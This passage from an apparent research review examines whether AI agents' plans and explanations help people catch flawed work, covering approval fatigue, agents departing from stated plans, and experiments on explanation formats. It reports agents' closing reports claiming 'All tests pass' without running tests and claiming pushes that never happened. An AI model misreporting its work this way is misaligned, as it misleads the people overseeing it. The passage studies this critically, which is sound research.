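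Like any overall approval rate, this one could reflect good or poor judgment. Suppose 30% of plans are flawed. A user who rejects 39% of all plans at random has a d′ of zero, while a user who rejects 90% of the flawed plans and 17% of the sound ones has the same overall rejection rate but a d′ of about 2.2. Anthropic would need to know which plans were flawed to tell these users apart.

In a coding study of permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, the display showed a clearly dangerous command in place of one prompt in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, slightly above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject.

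Anthropic published the test to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic check, so it stood to benefit from a poor human score. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect. The article also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands as the session went on, so the decline could mean either that they stopped noticing danger or that they became more willing to approve anything, like the factory inspectors at the end of a shift.

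People seem to check plans less carefully when little is at stake. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which browses the web and writes a report, first shows a research plan that the user can change. In *The Inventors of Deep Research*, an early 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, the product's developers said that nobody edited the plan in early tests. They added an edit button to draw attention to the option, but most people still just pressed start. A poor plan for a report comparing milk regulations, for example, wastes about five minutes. Someone new to a topic also may not know what the plan has left out.

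### How checking changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Over the same period, however, users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

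Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but not every interruption catches an error. In its sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people discovering a setting that changes this. Neither article breaks down plan rejections by experience.

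In the Claude Code sessions logged in SWE-chat, users also interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The rate hardly changed when the agent wrote nearly all the code. But many failures are obvious, such as a program crashing, and a count of complaints leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

Some of those errors are visible in the code. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. An automatic scanner also counted about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the nearly all-agent sessions, which suggests less scrutiny. But people may work that way on different kinds of projects, such as throwaway ones.

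Knowledge of the task probably matters more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. The comparison is partly circular because a language model rated each person's expertise from the transcript, based in part on whether they corrected the agent.

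Relying on agents may also erode that knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people pay less attention as approval requests pile up and lose skills that they hand over to machines. Anthropic's test supports the point about attention. The evidence on skill is more indirect. It includes an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's plan. The interview study did not test skill, though one developer described struggling with a change as small as a font size, because someone who has not written the code must first work out how it fits together.

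### Plans that agents abandon

Reading the plan instead of the work is safe only if the agent does what the plan says. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, checked whether agents do this, using an earlier release of the SWE-chat data with 5,851 sessions. For each session they compared up to three records: the plan the agent stated, the closing report it wrote for the user, and the log of its actions, which the surrounding software recorded automatically.

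The researchers sorted every step into six types, such as reading a file, writing one or running a command. They then measured how far the work departed from the plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is the number of planned steps, L is the log, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, but reads two files, changes one and stops. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so the divergence is one third.

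Across the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, the average divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. That percentage could be too high, because a language model extracted the steps from the agents' prose and sometimes invented them. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, 33 were not in the text, and invented steps are easily counted as abandoned. The percentage could also be too low, because the researchers matched steps to actions by type. An agent that planned to run the tests but ran a file search instead would still get credit for running a command.

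Abandoning a step is often sensible, because an agent learns about the code as it works. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later in sessions where it diverged more from the plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents that had been given plans, and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Even when a departure improves the result, though, the person who approved the plan has not reviewed what the agent did instead.

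### What the closing report leaves out

The closing report could reveal the change of course, but it covers little of the work. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is desirable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as tedious as the log. But readers can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign, because reports were almost as complete in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code (a difference of 1.6 percentage points).

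About a third of the claims were about results. One report said "All tests pass," but the log contained only searches through the test files and no command that ran a test. Another said that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log ended with a status check.

How common such claims are remains unclear. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model marked 66 of those claims as supported by the log, but the human checker marked only 36. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts. The human count can't be used to estimate the error rate for reports in general either, because the 99 claims were selected difficult cases.

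They also found that reports resembled the plan more, and the log less, as the two diverged (a rank correlation of 0.55). They interpret this as reports drifting back toward the abandoned plan. However, the correlation is weaker evidence of drift than it appears, because part of it follows from the scoring method. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan. It can score as closer only if the agent departs from the plan, and the larger the departure, the larger the possible gap between the two scores.

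### More detail about steps that never happen

A longer plan gives the agent more steps to abandon. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote a plan and then worked through a benchmark task. The agents could see the plan but were not forced to follow it. A run counted as faithful only if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, though it could add others. The table shows one model, DeepSeek-V4, on web-browsing tasks. The last column is an invented comparison in which the agent follows each step 80% of the time, whatever the plan's length.

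| Steps in the plan | Plans carried out in full | If the agent keeps each step 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 39% | 37% |
| 6–7 | 31% | 24% |
| 8–10 | 10% | 14% |
| More than 10 | 6% | Under 9% |

Even if an agent follows each step of a long plan as faithfully as each step of a short one, the reader of a ten-step plan would see about two steps that will not happen as written, compared with one in a five-step plan. Nothing would mark those steps. The share of plans with such steps varied widely between models and tasks, from 12% to 68%, but was generally higher for longer plans.

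Someone who reads the plan instead of checking the work may therefore be reading extra detail about things that never happened. That detail can still help a reader catch a bad idea before the agent acts on it, which is why the developers drafted plans so carefully. But it is a mistake to use the plan afterwards as evidence of what the agent did.

Laboratory participants made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. Attention also declined in both settings, and participants repairing plans in the study by He, Kim and colleagues checked less as they tired. But none of the everyday evidence isolates the effect of detail, because nobody varied how much the agents wrote while keeping the work the same. Long plans tend to come with large tasks, which are harder to check and more likely to go wrong whatever the plan says. Even if logs showed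 that developers rejected long plans less often, the cause could be the length of the plans, the size of the tasks or the care taken in drafting the plans.

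## Which features of a task decide whether detail helps

Experimenters can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the task by making the task harder while keeping the kind of explanation the same.

### Mazes that get harder to solve

The cost-benefit account predicts that an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it saves people a lot of effort in checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Each person saw mazes with four exits and an AI's suggestion of which exit to take. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, a highlighted path to the suggested exit that went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

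The first experiment used mazes of 10, 25 and 50 squares a side. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The highlighted path made no difference on the small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on the large ones. On the medium mazes, the reduction was small and could have been due to chance. People who saw the path on the large mazes also chose the right exit more often, so they weren't simply rejecting more suggestions.

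The second experiment gave the path as a long list of written directions ("left, left, up, right"). These describe the same kind of route, but the reader has to follow them square by square. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. This counts against the idea that longer explanations persuade people because of their length, although a list of directions isn't very persuasive writing.

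A third experiment made the mistakes more obvious. One version ended the path at the wall, and another colored the rest of the path blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong suggestion. Together they judged only about 45 wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could be as high as 7%. A program must detect the error to color the path this way, so it could reject the route itself. The same objection applies to the verdicts in the ball-moving experiment.

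The last two experiments tested whether people weigh costs against benefits. On large mazes, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Highlighting the path seems to have had a larger effect than raising the bonus (2.47 against 0.93 in the researchers' models). In the final experiment, 76 people chose between a fixed reward for working with the suggestion alone and a smaller one for also getting the explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People gave up the most credits for the explanations that helped most, whereas in several studies of language models, preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped.

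The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the cleanest on when explanations reduce overreliance, but they leave out a common kind of flawed plan. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, whereas a robot with an outdated map would draw a path that crosses no wall on the map, so the mistake would not be visible. The researchers also tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was, so the results provide little evidence about whether the explanations raised trust.

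### Hard to work out and hard to decide

Nobody seems to have repeated the maze experiments directly, but a similar experiment on another task had nearly the opposite result. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer and was right about 74% of the time. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI.

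On easy biographies, people with highlights agreed with fewer wrong suggestions than people without them. This benefit shrank as the decisions got harder (p = 0.039), and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with wrong suggestions slightly more often. The study used only 14 biographies with wrong suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups at any single level of difficulty when they used decisions without AI as a baseline.

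The two studies made their tasks difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work but has one clear answer, and a reader can see that a line crosses a wall without knowing the way out. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but two professions seem plausible. Highlighting the word "patients" doesn't show whether someone is a physician or a psychologist. Explanations may have helped in both studies when people could recognize a mistake from what they saw. This interpretation was made after the fact, though, and an experiment that varied both kinds of difficulty would test it better.

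Other results give reason not to generalize from mazes. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time but didn't reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations based on individual features increased overreliance, while explanations that showed examples improved decisions.

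How much effort checking takes also matters in ordinary reasoning problems. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four formats with nearly the same content. They caught 73.5% of the errors with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with three interactive formats, which let them step through the solution, run it like code or see it as a diagram. They were also slightly faster with the interactive formats. But nine in ten solutions in the problem set were wrong, so the study is weak evidence on whether the formats also caused false alarms.

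### A coding agent whose work passes its tests

Someone checking a route through a maze can see the walls, but someone reviewing an agent's code often has to create the evidence of a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

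People readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. People's confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

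Most people did check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required tests, but many of these checks couldn't have revealed the defect:

- In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work.
- In 40 cases people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30 of those 35 cases people recognized the defect, and in 26 they fixed it. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

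One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a canceled charge would have passed, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should be zero.

Programming skill helped people find defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

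Expecting mistakes may also help people catch them, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop is only suggestive. After people saw the results of the first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed also rose, from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the last three. They checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for some of that improvement.

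Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary how much the agent explained, so their study can't show whether more detail would have helped. But it suggests which detail would be worth adding. One line showing the balance after a refund would have exposed the ignored refunds, while a long walkthrough of the supplied example would not have.

### The studies side by side

The table compares 13 additions to an explanation. The two studies at the end, marked with an asterisk, did not vary detail. Each unmarked row compares versions within a single study. Comparisons between rows are much weaker, because the tasks, people and payments differed. The last column gives the share of errors caught before and after the addition, and some of these figures are estimates from group averages. A dash means the study has no usable comparison.

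| Study and what it added | Evidence of the flaw | Verdict in the text | Where the error lay | What people could check against | People and time | Share flawed | Trust or confidence | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: verdict and reason | Yes | True | A step or the goal | Rules of the task | Novices | 1 in 2 | No clear change | 76% to 88% (all judgments) |
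| Wright and colleagues: short reason | Points to it | None | False assumption | Commander's messages | Novices, several tasks at once | 1 in 3 | No clear change | 46% to 81% |
| Wright and colleagues: age of report added to reason | Ambiguous | None | False assumption | Commander's messages | Novices, several tasks at once | 1 in 3 | Up | 81% to 56% |
| Mercado and colleagues: reasoning and uncertainty | Yes | None | Choice of plan | A second plan | Novices | Some | Up | 55% to 81% |
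| Loft's group (2024): fuller display | Yes, but hard to spot | Repeats the error | Calculation or ignored condition | Symbols on the map | Students, 25 seconds | 1 in 4 | Up | No change |
| Wang and colleagues: confidence figure | Only a warning | Graded | Faulty camera | Nothing before entering | Novices | About 1 in 6 | Up | 43% to 72% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*: explanation | Rarely | Repeats the error | The answer | Little | Novices | 1 in 2 | Up | 22% to 17% |
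| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*: sources | Often | None | The answer | Little else | Novices | 1 in 2 | Up | 22% to 32% |
| Palod and colleagues: reasoning trace | Hard to find | Repeats the error | The answer | Little | Novices | 1 in 2 | — | 46% to 46% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: checklist and links | Sometimes | Repeats the agent's account | Execution or missing work | The web | Experienced users, five minutes | 1 in 2 | Up when people missed errors | 54% to 54% |
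| Vasconcelos and colleagues: path drawn on a large maze | Yes | None | A step | The maze | Novices | 1 in 5 | — | More |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues: path in words | Yes, but slow to check | None | A step | The maze | Novices | 1 in 5 | — | No change |
| Zhang and colleagues: highlighted words | No | None | The answer | Own knowledge | Graduates | About 1 in 4 | — | More on easy decisions only |
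| He and colleagues*: detailed plan | Hard to see | None | Missing or merged steps | The request and a tutorial | Novices | 1 in 2 | — | 3% to 27%, depending on task and group |
| Dissanayake and colleagues*: code that passed its checks | No | False reassurance | Execution | The brief and their own tests | Programmers | 2 in 3 | High throughout | 39% |

### Which features fit

The three studies that appear twice among the unmarked rows are the most useful part of the table, because within each study the people, the errors and the share of flawed plans stayed the same while the results differed. A short reason from RoboLeader, the convoy's route planner, helped people catch errors, but adding the age of the report undid much of the gain. Sources helped people reject wrong answers when explanations did not. A drawn path worked when written directions did not. The differences must therefore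 have come from the explanation, although the task could still change the size of the effect.

The results best fit the idea that detail helps when it gives people evidence they can easily use. In all five rows where the explanation contained or pointed to such evidence, people caught more errors or judged more plans correctly. They clearly did so in only two of the other eight. One was the robot's confidence figure, which gave no reason but fell when its sensors disagreed. The other was the highlighting on easy biographies, where people could supply the evidence themselves. The fuller vehicle display and the written directions both contained evidence, but it was not easy to use, and neither clearly helped.

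This pattern has the same weakness as Fok and Weld's list, because the classification came after the results. The second RoboLeader experiment doesn't fit the pattern, because reasons no longer reduced errors when the map already showed many hazards. To help, an explanation probably has to provide evidence that the reader doesn't already have.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, found a similar limit when 19 students judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the model's reasoning, a difference well within chance. Language models that had to judge without first working anything out improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the reasoning. When these models served as raters, rewording explanations didn't help them catch errors, but adding outside information, such as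 a fact check or a comparison with other attempts at the problem, did. Nobody has yet shown that the added information helps human readers as much.

A verdict in the text helps only if it doesn't depend on the planner's mistake. In the four rows of the table where the text repeated the planner's error as a conclusion, people caught no more errors. A true verdict led to more correct judgments, and a graded one also helped. But these comparisons are between different tasks, and no experiment in the table added a verdict while keeping the evidence the same.

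Park and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of how the type of error affects detection, planting different errors in reasoning with the same kind of content. Participants' ability to detect errors, adjusted for false alarms (d′), was about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Missing steps also lowered trust less than the other errors (from 3.23 to 2.86 out of 7, compared with 2.33 and 2.22), and they were the most common error in six models' own reasoning. But the type of error doesn't separate the successes from the failures in the table. People caught many of the ball-moving robot's missing steps without help because they knew its rules, while few noticed that the credit card plan lacked a card number.

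Detail may help most when people know too little to find a flaw easily on their own but enough to recognize it when they see the evidence. Zhu and colleagues' students gained nothing from reasoning about problems they could mostly judge alone, and the highlighted path didn't help on small mazes. The highlighted words also didn't help people who couldn't decide between two professions. The idea that knowledge matters in this way is plausible, but it draws on different tasks, and nobody has tested it in one experiment. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues doesn't fit it easily, because its participants had experience with agents and could search the web, yet the new interface didn't help them catch more errors.

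The effect of expertise is hard to judge from the table because almost all the participants were novices. The programmers' results suggest that experts would use good evidence better than novices, but they don't show that experts gain more from longer explanations.

Time pressure and the share of flawed plans don't distinguish the rows either, but experiments by Tatasciore and Loft on time pressure and by Gegoff and colleagues on expected reliability suggest that both affect how people use an explanation. The maze experiment with bonuses suggests that rewards do too. These features probably determine whether people look for evidence, but whether they find any depends on the explanation.

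Trust is a poor guide to whether detail helps people catch errors. In different cases, trust or confidence rose when people caught more errors, the same number or fewer. In the ball-moving experiment and the first RoboLeader experiment, people judged better without any clear change in trust.

### One travel plan, three explanations

An invented example shows how explanations of the same length can differ in what they let a reader check. A traveler wants to reach an island tonight, and a travel agent program proposes this plan: fly to the coast, landing at 17:40; take the airport bus to the harbor; take the last ferry at 18:30; and check in at the hotel. The bus is too slow, so the traveler will miss the ferry. Each of these explanations has 38 words:

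- **Reassuring:** "This route keeps the journey simple and cheap. It needs no taxi, no rental car and no night at the airport. Each part follows smoothly from the last, and you will wake up on the island tomorrow morning."
- **More steps:** "After landing, collect your bag and follow the signs to the bus stop. Board the harbor bus and get off at the last stop. Walk to the ferry terminal, show your ticket and find a seat on deck."
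- **Checkable:** "The airport bus leaves on the hour and on the half hour, and it takes 45 minutes to reach the harbor. After a 17:40 landing, the first one you can catch is the bus that leaves at 18:00."

Only the checkable explanation lets the reader see that the bus arrives at 18:45, 15 minutes after the ferry leaves. It includes no verdict on the plan, but the reader can reach one with a single addition.

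In a town where the bus takes 20 minutes, the same traveler reaches the harbor at 18:20, in time for the ferry, so the plan is sound. The plan reads the same in both towns, and so do the reassuring explanation and the one with more steps. A reader who knows nothing else about the buses can't tell the two plans apart and will approve both equally often. However much these explanations change the reader's trust, d′ stays at zero. The checkable explanation differs between the towns by one number, which determines whether the plan works.

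A reader who has taken the slow bus before could catch the mistake with any of the three explanations, or with none. Even the checkable explanation could lose some of its value if the program added "so you will reach the ferry in good time." The evidence would then appear beside a conclusion that contradicts it, as on the vehicle display where labels repeated the faulty calculation. Some readers would accept the conclusion without adding up the times.

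The checkable explanation also fails if the program, like a robot with an outdated map, has the wrong information about the bus. If its timetable says that the slow bus takes 20 minutes, the times will add up, and the reader will have a better reason than before to approve a plan that leaves them stranded. As with RoboLeader's reports, giving the timetable's age might not help. A link to the bus company's current timetable would reveal the error, but only to readers who opened it.
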